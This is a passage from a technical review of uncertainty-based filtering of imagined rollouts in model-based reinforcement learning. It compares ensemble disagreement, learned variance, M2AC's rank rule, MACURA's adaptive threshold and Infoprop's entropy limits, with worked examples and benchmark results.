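Abbas and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from the wavy curve *y* = *x* + sin 4*x* + sin 13*x*. An ensemble of the largest networks fitted the curve, and its members correctly disagreed outside the range of the data. The two smaller sizes failed to fit parts of the curve inside that range. The learned variance reliably reflected these errors. Ensembles did not, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the prediction changes, or two ensemble variants that add fixed random networks to the members. One of the failing networks had 2,048 units in a single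 layer, which is enough in principle to trace this curve closely. Shared errors can evidently come from how a network trains as well as from its size.

Abbas and colleagues then tested Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings a two-link arm upwards. The agent used rollouts to compute better targets for its critic rather than to generate training data. This could speed up learning with models of 64 or 128 hidden units, but severely harmed it with models of 16 or 4. They then gave each rollout length a weight that fell as the learned variance added up along the rollout. With these weights, the agents with the small models reached the same final performance as an agent without a model, and reached it sooner. When the weights came from ensemble variance instead, the agent with the 4-unit model did about as well early on, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training.

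A further measurement supports their explanation that the collapse happens because the ensemble members converge on similar wrong answers. They trained 20 networks of 4 units each and tracked how well each kind of variance correlated with the true squared error. As training went on, the ensemble variance correlated less with the error, while the learned variance correlated more. Their sum, the total variance, correlated best throughout.

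These networks were far smaller than those in MBPO, so the experiments show what happens when capacity is short but not how often that occurs on a real robot. The remedy also has a drawback that did not appear on Acrobot, because its dynamics are deterministic. A large learned variance can mean a poor fit or a noisy environment, and the loss does not distinguish the two, so a mask based on it would reject noisy transitions even where the model is accurate. Such a mask would also miss some of the uncertainty that disagreement between ensemble members detects. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, uses the largest learned standard deviation in the ensemble as its score. In the three-member example that score is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if all three members agreed.

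The learned variance is useful only if the model is trained with the loss above. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of a dynamics model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The code samples from the predicted normal distribution and penalises the sample's squared distance from the target. On average the penalty is (*y* − μ)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the data or poor the fit. On synthetic data with known noise, a variance head trained this way predicted a standard deviation 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss recovered the right level. In the published model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. A pairwise score that divides by such a variance would be meaningless.

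### Cheaper than a full ensemble

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) reduced the computation of the ANYmal model's ensemble by having its members share most of the network. One recurrent network summarises the robot's recent history and feeds five small prediction heads, whose disagreement is the score. They reported that this score closely followed the prediction error along a rollout.

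Sharing parameters, however, limits how much the ensemble members can disagree. In Singh's measurement, each member shares 89% of its parameters with every other, so the heads can differ only in how they use the shared network's output. On four held-out trajectories, the shared ensemble's mean squared one-step error was 7.6 times what its spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for five separately trained networks. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so their independence may not fully explain the difference.

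Another way to reduce computation is to leave the main model unchanged and train a small ensemble beside it just to produce the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does this for a large model that predicts a compressed internal state, and reports more reliable scores than those from an ensemble inside the model. *Biased Dreams* (2026) questions whether uncertainty in such a compressed state reflects how reliable the predictions are.

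*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) trains a single regression model to estimate the uncertainty an ensemble would give. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compared dropout, ensembles and two single-pass methods. Their theoretical review found no guarantee that an ensemble's uncertainty falls as data accumulate, or that it is meaningful far from the data. A mask needs the first property for its trusted region to grow reliably and the second to keep out badly wrong predictions. Of the four methods, they judged that only evidential networks, which predict the parameters of a distribution over possible outcome distributions, had all the properties they wanted. But they studied agents that learn values without a model, so their findings may not apply to predicting a robot's next state.

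### Ranking errors and measuring their size

A score can rank transitions correctly by error and still be far from the size of the error, as Singh found in the published ANYmal model. Over the first 100 steps of its rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Both quantities tend to grow along a rollout, so the step count would also correlate with error, but disagreement did better than the count. It also ranked errors better than the size of the model's predicted change in state, which requires no extra computation, although that comparison was clear only on shorter stretches of data.

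The ensemble members' disagreement was too small even after one step. If it were an accurate standard deviation for normally distributed errors, the true value would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time. It did so 16% of the time after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Part of the shortfall over 100 steps is because the code feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them during rollouts, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure over 100 steps rose to 33%.

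A mask that ranks transitions needs only their order to be right. A mask with a fixed threshold can also tolerate disagreement that is off by a constant factor, because the designer tunes the threshold, but a changing factor is harder to correct for. To restore the 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Much of that growth reflects accumulated error, which a one-step score is not meant to measure, so it does not show that a mask's one-step decisions get worse along the rollout. The growth matters more for methods that add up scores, such as Infoprop, the rollout method in the 2026 paper by Frauenknecht and colleagues, which sums an entropy-based score along each rollout.

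An obvious repair is to rescale the predicted uncertainty. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each rollout length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. With the multipliers, close to 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation at every length. At 100 steps, 84% fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because large errors were more frequent than in a normal distribution. Those large errors set ε in the performance bounds. On episodes that the models had never seen, the multipliers passed only 72 of 180 checks. These results come from one robot, one gait and 10,000 recorded steps, and Singh did not train a policy, so the harm that a wrong scale does to an agent remains unmeasured.

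Conformal prediction is a more formal version of the same repair. The designer computes the ratio of error to score on held-out transitions, takes, say, the 90th percentile of those ratios, and multiplies every later score by it. The true error then stays below the rescaled score about 90% of the time, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this requires the held-out and later data to be exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together. A single multiplier can also be too large for some states and too small for others, so *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adjusts the correction to the surroundings that a robot's camera shows.

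A Dyna-style agent breaks the exchangeability condition whenever its policy changes, because imagined rollouts then visit states and actions that the held-out transitions do not represent. The agent can recalibrate on new real transitions, but these cover only states and actions it has already tried, and the mask also has to filter predictions for those it has not.

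## Keeping the most certain fraction of imagined data

Explicit masking in Dyna-style training began with Pan and colleagues' Masked Model-based Actor-Critic (M2AC). M2AC modifies MBPO by ranking each batch of imagined transitions by uncertainty and storing only the most certain fraction in the model buffer.

In Pan and colleagues' theorem, the gap grows with both the largest accepted error ε and the share *w* of steps that use the model. They doubted that anyone could limit ε directly, but a designer can always set *w*. M2AC therefore fixes *w* in advance and uses the score only to choose which transitions to keep.

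### One round of imagined data

In each epoch the agent takes 1,000 real steps, retrains its ensemble, and then generates imagined data. Each network in the ensemble predicts both the next state and the reward.

1. It draws a batch of *B* states at random from the real buffer.
2. In each state the policy chooses an action, and every network predicts the outcome. The agent picks one network at random and samples the next state and the reward *r̃* from its bell curve.
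3. It computes the one-versus-rest score *u* for each transition.
4. It sorts the batch by score and keeps the *wB* transitions with the lowest scores, rounded down. The fraction *w* is the masking rate.
5. It subtracts α*u* from the reward of each kept transition, with α = 0.001, and puts the transition in the model buffer. The state, action and next state stay as they were.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 from the new states until the rollouts reach a maximum length *H*_max.

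SAC then trains the critic and the policy on both buffers.

The penalty in step 5 is small. In the earlier three-member example, the transition that the outlying network generated had a score of 50, so 0.05 would be deducted from its reward. For a score of 1.6, the deduction would be 0.0016. Unlike the ranking, the penalty depends on the size of the scores, so if every score were ten times larger, the agent would keep the same transitions but deduct ten times as much. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Pan and colleagues questioned whether a score that only rises with the error was enough for this part of the method.

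For one-step rollouts the masking rate is 0.5. For longer ones it falls with the depth *h* of the step, counted from zero:

$$w_h=\frac{H_{\max}-h}{2\,(H_{\max}+1)}$$

At *H*_max = 10, the rate falls from 0.45 at the first step to 0.045 at the last. It averages 0.25 over the rollout for every *H*_max, so a longer rollout supplies more transitions in total but fewer from its last steps, where compounding error is worst. The rate depends only on depth, not on the stage of training.

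### After a rejection

M2AC has two rollout modes. In the non-stop mode, every rollout runs for *H*_max steps, and the agent stores the transitions that pass the mask. In the hard-stop mode, a rollout ends at its first rejected transition, so each step starts with fewer rollouts than the one before. The counts below are for *H*_max = 4 and 1,000 starting states.

| Depth *h* | Rate | Non-stop: predicted | Non-stop: kept | Hard-stop: predicted | Hard-stop: kept |
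|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 2 |
| Total | | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,544 | 546 |

In non-stop mode, a transition at depth 3 may start from a state that the model reached through a prediction the mask rejected. The critic can still use this transition, because it learns from single transitions. If the model is accurate at that state and action, the stored transition is a fair sample of the real dynamics, even if the robot would never have reached that state by that route. In that case, the worst outcome is some wasted training on an irrelevant state.

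The hard-stop mode matches the hybrid rollout in the theorem, which never returns to the model after the first rejection. For the critic, Pan and colleagues define a different value, which chooses between model and reality afresh at every step:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\tilde Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } M(s,a)=0\\[4pt] \tilde r-\alpha\epsilon+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\tilde Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } M(s,a)=1\end{cases}$$

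This value never exceeds the true one. If we put the true values on the right-hand side and apply the rule once, nothing changes where *M* is 0. Where *M* is 1, replacing the real dynamics with the model can raise the average next value by at most ε times the width of the range of possible values, which is 2*r*_max/(1−γ). The penalty αε equals that amount, so the result cannot exceed the true value. Every further application starts from values that are no higher, so its results cannot exceed the true values either. This argument doesn't depend on the order of trusted and untrusted pairs, so a rollout may pass through a rejected pair and still supply usable data afterwards. The guarantee requires the full penalty, which the experiments did not use.

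Pan and colleagues compared the modes on a HalfCheetah with strong random disturbances to its actions. The hard-stop mode took less computing time, but the non-stop mode gave better returns, which they attribute to more varied imagined transitions. The modes also produce different amounts of data. The decaying rate suits the non-stop mode, but the hard-stop mode applies it to a batch that has already shrunk. At *H*_max = 10, hard-stop rollouts from 1,000 states end after six steps and yield 733 transitions, against 2,495 in the non-stop mode. A hard-stop mode with a gentler schedule might have done better.

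### Results on standard and noisy tasks

The main benchmark was four MuJoCo tasks with deterministic dynamics, including Swimmer and Humanoid. Each curve averaged 7 runs of 200,000 real steps, or 300,000 on Humanoid. The experiments compared M2AC, in its non-stop mode, with two model-free methods, SAC and PPO, and two model-based ones, MBPO and STEVE. STEVE uses the model to improve the critic's targets and gives less weight to rollouts whose targets vary more. Pan and colleagues tested the model-based methods with maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10.

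M2AC matched the best model-free method with about a fifth as many real steps. At a rollout length of 1 it only equalled MBPO. Pan and colleagues explain that the model is almost certain about a single step from a real state, so a mask has little to remove. At lengths of 4 and above, MBPO's returns dropped rapidly, while M2AC's held up and sometimes improved. One reviewer described longer rollouts as working only slightly better than short ones. On these tasks, the mask therefore did more to keep long rollouts from lowering returns than to raise the best achievable score.

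STEVE did worse than MBPO when each used its best rollout length, but better when both used long rollouts. This supports the view that uncertainty matters mainly when rollouts are long. M2AC beat STEVE on every task except Swimmer, an exception Pan and colleagues attribute to STEVE's different model-free agent.

Whether this counts as a win over MBPO depends on how MBPO should be used. Janner and colleagues kept rollouts short or lengthened them gradually, so they would not have chosen a fixed length of 10 from the start. Pan and colleagues answer that nobody knows the right length beforehand on a real problem, and that a method should tolerate a poor guess. That is a reasonable argument for valuing robustness. However, Pan and colleagues also ran MBPO with M2AC's training configuration, which lists 10 policy updates per real step. Janner and colleagues used 20 to 40, so MBPO may not have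 been at its best.

In a second set of experiments, the environment added random noise to the agent's action at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The agent could not observe this noise. Agents had 25,000 real steps (25 full episodes) to learn HalfCheetah and 50,000 to learn Walker2d, which has a two-legged walker that can fall over. Each result is an average over 10 runs.

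| Task | MBPO | M2AC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy HalfCheetah | Returns fell quickly as noise increased | Robust to rollout length, even at a noise level of 0.2 |
| Noisy Walker2d | Learned hardly anything | Learned, but returns fell with longer rollouts |

The large difference here is the best evidence for M2AC. The decline on Walker2d, however, shows a limit of the method. Pan and colleagues suggest that the task is harder and so more sensitive to model error. If so, the mask let too many errors through.

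Another reviewer thought 7 and 10 runs were too few and asked for at least 30. The reviewer also asked how model-free methods would do on the noisy tasks. The noise experiments compared only MBPO and M2AC, so they cannot show whether using a learned model was better than using none on those tasks. Frauenknecht and colleagues struggled to get stable results from their own implementation of M2AC.

### When the whole batch is bad, or good

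M2AC keeps the samples whose uncertainty is small compared with the rest of the batch. Three batches of ten transitions with a masking rate of 0.4 show the consequences, which arise even if the score orders the errors perfectly.

| Batch | True errors | Worst error kept | Smallest error discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Four from 0.01 to 0.04, six from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| All bad | From 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
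| All good | From 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the mixed batch the rule makes no mistakes. In the bad batch it still keeps four transitions, with errors up to 0.45, and the theorem's gap is eleven times larger than in the mixed batch because ε is larger and *w* is not. Batches early in training may well look like this, since the model has seen little data. In the good batch, typical of late training, the rule discards six transitions that the agent could have used. The agent can imagine more transitions with little computation, but ranking will again remove the least familiar ones, so it is harder to recover the lost variety than the lost quantity.

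A reviewer made the same objection in 2020, writing that a constant rate throughout training seemed "unlikely to be close to optimal". Frauenknecht and colleagues later measured the effect on Walker2d. Under the rank rule, the average rollout length stayed the same throughout training, even as the model improved. The stored data were on average less uncertain than MBPO's, but early in training they were substantially more uncertain than data that had passed a threshold. On Humanoid, replacing the threshold in their own algorithm with the rank rule substantially reduced performance. The rank rule they describe ends a fixed share of rollouts after each step, as in the hard-stop mode, so they probably used the weaker version of M2AC.

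Bad batches can cause both ranking and threshold rules to fail. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran M2AC with one-step rollouts on humanoid-stand, one of the DeepMind Control tasks where MBPO had failed. M2AC kept five of every ten candidates, and the agent never improved on a random policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues' threshold rule, which can reject all ten, also failed because it still admitted harmful transitions. Both methods recovered once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled rewards and states separately and had the networks predict the next state directly instead of the change in state.

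The rule works surprisingly well given these weaknesses. One reviewer noticed that M2AC performed well even when it discarded few transitions, and wondered whether most of the harm in model-based training comes from a few extreme errors that cause huge updates. If so, almost any ranking would help, because the extreme errors are a minority of most batches and would be ranked last. Frauenknecht and colleagues report from experience that rare, very bad transitions strongly influence learning. This fits the reviewer's explanation, but neither they nor Pan and colleagues tested it directly.

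### The rank rule in later methods

Some later work still ranked the imagined data but used a different score. Lyu, Li and Lu (2022), in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, trained a second, backward model that predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. The forward model predicts a next state, the backward model predicts the state before it, and the score is the distance between that prediction and the true starting state. The method keeps the 20% of each batch with the smallest distance. They rejected a fixed threshold because a designer would have to tune it for every dataset.

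They worked in the offline setting, on a simulated robotic hand that twirls a pen or hammers a nail, and added the imagined data to the training set of BCQ, a model-free algorithm. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they also tested a control mask that discards imagined data at random. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, and each score is the average of 5 runs.

| Imagined data added | Pen, cloned | Pen, expert | Hammer, cloned | Hammer, expert |
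|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 114.9 | 0.4 | 107.2 |
| Random 20% | 41.2 | 112.6 | 0.9 | 104.2 |
| 20% with lowest ensemble variance | 40.4 | 118.8 | 0.4 | 125.5 |
| 20% with lowest forward-backward distance | 54.7 | 127.6 | 4.3 | 128.9 |

Discarding imagined data at random did not help, so using less of it was not enough on these tasks. Choosing data by ensemble variance helped on the two expert datasets but not on the two cloned ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure on the cloned datasets to errors that all the networks share. The forward-backward score was best on all four datasets, although its lead on the last was small.

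Other work still sorts the imagined data but changes the fraction kept during training, which addresses the reviewer's complaint about a constant rate. *When to Trust Your Data* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds such a filter to MBPO. It sorts imagined states by their distance to the nearest state in the real buffer, which requires no ensemble. The filter discards everything beyond the first rollout step in the first episode and nothing in the last, and the discarded share falls linearly in between. On three MuJoCo tasks, the filtered version needed fewer real steps than MBPO, even with a single network as its model. However, it also used longer rollouts than the MBPO baseline, and two of the three tasks had only one run. The schedule depends on the episode number and not on how good the model is, so even if learning stalls, the filter admits every bad transition by the last episode.

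More recent methods mostly no longer keep a fixed fraction of the imagined data. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop rollouts at an uncertainty threshold, and *WIMLE* (2026) keeps every imagined transition but gives uncertain ones less weight. *IPD* (2026), an offline method, still uses ranking, but to pick the recorded states where an imagined plan would improve most on what happened in the data. It separately restricts the plans to regions where the model is confident.

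An absolute limit has also proved useful in training the model itself. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) trained a model of a four-legged robot on its own multi-step predictions, and cut each sequence short once the ensemble's disagreement passed a limit measured during a warm-up phase. As the model improved, disagreement fell and the sequences grew longer, which a fixed fraction would have prevented. The model reached accuracy comparable to that of one trained on fixed 32-step sequences, with about 72% fewer prediction steps. Like M2AC's quota, this method still keeps some data however uncertain the model is, because every sequence runs for at least four steps.

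## Stopping a rollout at an uncertainty threshold

The rank rule kept four transitions from each of the batches of ten above, whereas a limit of 0.2 on the error would keep four from the mixed batch, none from the bad one and all ten from the good one. A good limit is hard to choose because uncertainty scores have no natural unit and their size changes as the model learns. Frauenknecht and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Model-Based Actor-Critic with Uncertainty-Aware Rollout Adaption (MACURA), which keeps the MBPO loop but computes a threshold from the ensemble's scores at states the agent has visited in the real environment.

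### How MACURA sets its threshold

Each round of imagined data begins with *M* parallel rollouts from random states in the real buffer. The policy chooses an action in each state, the ensemble predicts the outcome, and MACURA computes the pairwise GJS score of every first step. The base uncertainty *û*ₖ of round *k* is the 95% quantile of these *M* scores, the value that 95% of them do not exceed. After *K* rounds the threshold is

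$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k$$

where ξ is a scaling factor, the one part of the rule that the designer tunes for each task. The ensemble has trained on these states, so its scores there give a reference for what counts as certain. Averaging over rounds keeps κ from jumping.

MACURA continues a rollout while its score stays below κ. When the score reaches κ, MACURA discards that transition and ends the rollout, as M2AC does in its hard-stop mode. It also limits every rollout to ten steps, because the gap in Theorem 4.1 grows with rollout length even inside the trusted region. MACURA drops M2AC's uncertainty penalty on the reward, which Frauenknecht and colleagues thought could slow the growth of the trusted region.

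In this example with invented scores, a round has 20 rollouts of at most five steps, ξ is 1, and the two earlier rounds had base uncertainties of 12 and 9. In the third round, 19 of the first-step scores are 6 or less and one is 11, so the base uncertainty is 6 and κ is (12 + 9 + 6)/3 = 9. Four of the 20 rollouts go as follows.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Transitions stored |
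|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | – | 3 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 12 | – | – | 2 |
| D | 11 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

These four rollouts store 10 transitions out of a possible 20. The amount of imagined data now varies from round to round, and too many updates on too little data make value learning unstable. MACURA therefore sets the number of agent updates per real step to

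$$G=\text{round}\left(G_{\max}\,\frac{|\mathcal D_{\text{mod}}|}{|\mathcal D_{\text{mod}}|_{\max}}\right)$$

the maximum number of updates times the fraction of the model buffer that is full. If all 20 rollouts store half of what they could and *G*_max is 40, the agent makes 20 updates. In practice the buffer was about half full, so Frauenknecht and colleagues set *G*_max to twice MBPO's number of updates.

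The threshold κ is relative to the model's own uncertainty. In the first round it is ξ times that round's quantile, so at ξ = 1 about 95% of first-step transitions pass however bad the model is. In later rounds κ averages over all rounds so far, so it responds slowly to change. If scores doubled in round 50 after 49 steady rounds, κ would rise by only 2%, and the rule would reject many transitions that a rule based on the current batch would accept. κ also falls slowly when the model improves. If the base uncertainty were 100 for ten rounds and 20 for the next forty, κ would be 36, almost twice the current level, and would admit transitions that are unusually uncertain for the improved model.

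The scaling factor matters as much. Frauenknecht and colleagues used values from 0.3 on Walker2d to 30 on Hopper. At 0.3 the rule can reject most first steps, while at 30 it stops only rollouts whose scores rise far above those on real states.

### MACURA's results

The main comparison covered five MuJoCo tasks (Humanoid, Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper), with five runs of each method and 125,000 to 400,000 real steps per run. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, and its lead was clearest on Humanoid and Ant. Its final returns matched or exceeded those of SAC, which learned far more slowly than any of the model-based methods. MBPO with finely tuned rollout schedules could compete with M2AC.

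Several differences besides the threshold favoured MACURA. It added temporally correlated noise to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise, and in some environments MBPO was competitive with MACURA when given the same noise. M2AC had no public code, so Frauenknecht and colleagues wrote their own version. On Humanoid, its model networks had 200 units per layer, compared with MACURA's 400, and its agent networks were half as wide as MACURA's. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for MACURA as a whole than for the threshold alone.

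The ablations on Humanoid are better evidence, because they change one part of MACURA at a time. Returns dropped under the rank rule, and training diverged with the one-versus-rest score. Using a fixed 20 updates per step reduced performance only moderately. A fixed κ made training unstable, at a stage that depended on its value. Frauenknecht and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from combining the threshold rule, the adaptive κ and the GJS score, but these ablations cover only one task.

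They also repeated Pan and colleagues' noisy HalfCheetah experiment, and MACURA beat both MBPO and M2AC at all three noise levels. M2AC had done well in the original test, so this result is fairly direct evidence against the rank rule, though the M2AC code was a reimplementation.

On Walker2d, MACURA's rollouts started short and lengthened as the model improved, while MBPO's stayed at one step and M2AC's average rollout length stayed constant. MACURA's average length can fall below one step because its rule can reject the first transition. Its number of updates also grew, from below the fixed 30 of MBPO and M2AC to slightly above 40. Giving MBPO and M2AC 40 updates did not produce stable learning. Filtered data may tolerate more updates, or MACURA may benefit from making few updates early, when the data are poor. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because MBPO and M2AC made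 40 updates from the start.

On Humanoid, the threshold started comparatively high and fell during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues see this as desirable, because rough data are enough to learn a first policy and only later refinement needs precise data. But the threshold is meant to keep the policy from exploiting model errors, which is easiest early in training. The high early threshold seems acceptable because the agent can still learn a great deal from inaccurate data.

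The threshold did not prevent instability in long training. When Frauenknecht and colleagues extended HalfCheetah training from 400,000 to a million real steps, both MBPO and MACURA became unstable. They attribute this to the model or the critic overfitting after repeated training on similar data.

### Removing the model's error from the prediction

MACURA determines where to stop a rollout but generates each step as MBPO does, by sampling from one randomly chosen network (trajectory sampling). The networks' disagreement therefore still enters the imagined states as noise. In 2025 Frauenknecht and colleagues proposed Infoprop, which separates this noise from the environment's own randomness and removes the noise from the prediction.

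In one state dimension, with *E* networks that predict means μₑ and variances σₑ², Infoprop first estimates the environment's noise and average next state, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise:

$$\bar\sigma^2=\left(\frac1E\sum_e\frac1{\sigma_e^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_e\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

The spread of the networks' means around μ̄ measures the model's error:

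$$\sigma_\Delta^2=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}$$

*K* is the share of the total variance that comes from the environment. It is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and near 0 when they disagree by much more than the noise. Infoprop then draws a state *ŝ* by trajectory sampling and treats it as a noisy measurement of what the environment would have done. It applies a Kalman update, the standard formula for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement. The new state comes from a bell curve with

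$$\tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$$

The correction pulls *ŝ* back towards the average, more strongly when the networks disagree more. The resulting states have exactly the estimated variance of the environment, σ̄², because the pulled-back mean has variance *K*²(σ̄² + σ_Δ²) = *K*σ̄² and the remaining (1 − *K*)σ̄² is then added.

The remaining variance σ̃² provides the uncertainty score. Infoprop converts it into an entropy, the average number of bits needed to locate the real state to within a grid step δ once *ŝ* is known:

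$$\mathbb H=\tfrac12\log_2\left(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2\right)-\log_2\delta$$

With a perfect model, *ŝ* completely determines the environment's state, so no information is lost. The table applies the formulas to three of the earlier predictions, using a predicted variance of 0.01 and a grid step of 0.001 for each.

| Networks' means | σ_Δ² | *K* | Remaining standard deviation | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
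| 1.08, 1.10, 1.12 | 0.00027 | 0.97 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 8.7 |
| 40, 55, 70 | 150 | 0.00007 | 0.100 | 8.7 |

In the last row, trajectory sampling would scatter the next state between about 40 and 70, while Infoprop confidently predicts 55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, on almost no evidence. Infoprop therefore depends on its stopping rule more than trajectory sampling does, because the imagined data no longer shows the models' disagreement.

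The two bad rows also lose the same number of bits, although their disagreement differs almost 700-fold. The remaining variance cannot exceed σ̄², so the score levels off at a value set by the predicted noise. The pairwise GJS score is 8.3 for one row and about 5,600 for the other. If each network in the last row predicted a standard deviation of 0.01, the score in bits would drop to 5.4, below that of the well-modelled state in the first row. Networks can predict almost any variance on unfamiliar inputs, so this reversal is possible in principle.

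Infoprop assumes that, inside the trusted region, the networks' errors average out to zero and the networks do not underestimate the environment's noise. The first assumption fails when all the networks share the same errors. The second fails when the learned variance is badly wrong, as it was in the ANYmal model that Singh examined.

### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

Infoprop ends a rollout when either of two conditions fails. The first defines the trusted region, and the second limits the information lost since the rollout began:

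$$\mathbb H(\tilde S_{t+1})\le\lambda_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t'=0}^{t}\mathbb H(\tilde S_{t'+1})\le\lambda_2$$

Here *S̃*ₜ₊₁ is the corrected next state. In a 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe violating λ₁ as the rollout going out of distribution and violating λ₂ as small errors accumulating.

A single-step limit cannot detect accumulated error because it applies to each prediction separately. In the growth example, the model's rule was equally wrong at every step, but the error built up. Suppose λ₁ is 6 bits and λ₂ is 100, and three rollouts lose the following invented amounts.

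| Rollout | Bits lost per step | Steps kept | Limit that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at every step | 100 | Total |
| B | 4 at every step | 25 | Total |
| C | 1, 1, then 9 | 2 | Single step |

A single-step limit would never stop rollout B. Rollout C has lost only 11 bits in total when it reaches a bad prediction, so a limit on the total alone would not stop it there. MACURA's cap of ten steps would stop A and B at the same point, which is far too early for A.

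Infoprop sets its thresholds from the real buffer. After each retraining, it predicts one step from every recorded state and action and computes the entropies. λ₁ is their 99% quantile. λ₂ is their 1% quantile multiplied by 100, so a rollout may run for a hundred steps if every step is as accurate as the most accurate 1% of the recorded data, and for fewer if its steps are less accurate. Infoprop computes separate limits for each state dimension and stops the rollout when any one of them is exceeded. MACURA takes its reference scores from the current policy's actions, so a policy that moves to unfamiliar actions raises its own threshold. Infoprop avoids this by using the recorded actions.

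The total counts every step equally, even though early errors fade in a stable system and grow in an unstable one. Where it stops a rollout also depends on the grid step. Halving the grid step adds one bit to every prediction, which shifts λ₁ and the scores equally, so comparing them gives the same result. But in the example, the 1% quantile would rise from 1 bit to 2, λ₂ from 100 to 200, and rollout B's loss from 4 to 5 bits per step, so B would now run for 40 steps.

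### Infoprop-Dyna's returns and data

Infoprop-Dyna is the MBPO loop with Infoprop rollouts. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the quality of its data on Hopper after 120,000 real steps of training. Over 20 steps without a stopping rule, Infoprop rollouts stayed much closer to the real distribution than rollouts generated by trajectory sampling from the same ensemble. With the stopping rules, Infoprop rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and remained consistent, while MBPO's spread widely within the 11 steps its schedule prescribed. MACURA's rollouts, which end after at most ten steps, were better than MBPO's.

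All three methods were then allowed 100 steps. MBPO's rollouts scattered widely. MACURA's were more consistent, especially near the start, but its single-step threshold did not keep them consistent over many steps. This is good evidence for the cumulative limit, though the way each step was generated also differed, so the limit does not explain all of the improvement. For the one Hopper state variable shown, Infoprop-Dyna's model buffer followed the real buffer closely throughout training, while those of MBPO and MACURA contained severe outliers.

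Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop-Dyna on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, with five runs per task. Its returns matched or exceeded MACURA's and were clearly higher than MBPO's, and it beat SAC with a fraction of the real steps. Its average rollouts were substantially longer than those of earlier methods on every task except Ant, where they became shorter as training went on. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to its first data and then generalised poorly. They used the same stopping settings on all four tasks without tuning them, which is an advantage over MACURA, which uses a task-specific ξ. They took the curves for the other methods from their 2024 paper.

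Infoprop-Dyna's gain in returns over MACURA is small compared with its gain in data quality. On Humanoid, it learned more slowly than MACURA, and its returns became unstable towards the end of training. The drops in returns coincided with peaks in the critic's loss, while the imagined data still matched the real distribution. Frauenknecht and colleagues had already limited Infoprop-Dyna to 10 updates per real step, and more updates made the instability start earlier. They attribute the instability to the critic overfitting and losing plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data.

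A test on Hopper supports this explanation. They varied the quantile that sets λ₁, where a lower value filters more strictly.

| Quantile for λ₁ | Data | Learning on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Best of the three | Unstable throughout |
| 0.99 (the standard setting) | Intermediate | Less stable than at 0.9999 |
| 0.9999 | Least filtered | Most stable |

With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic and policy networks, learning was stable even at 0.97. So the strict filter had kept everything the agent needed but exposed a weakness in its training, similar to what happens when a model-free agent makes too many updates on too little data. MACURA had the same problem at low values of ξ. A designer who tightens the threshold may therefore need to change the agent as well.

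### On a real robot

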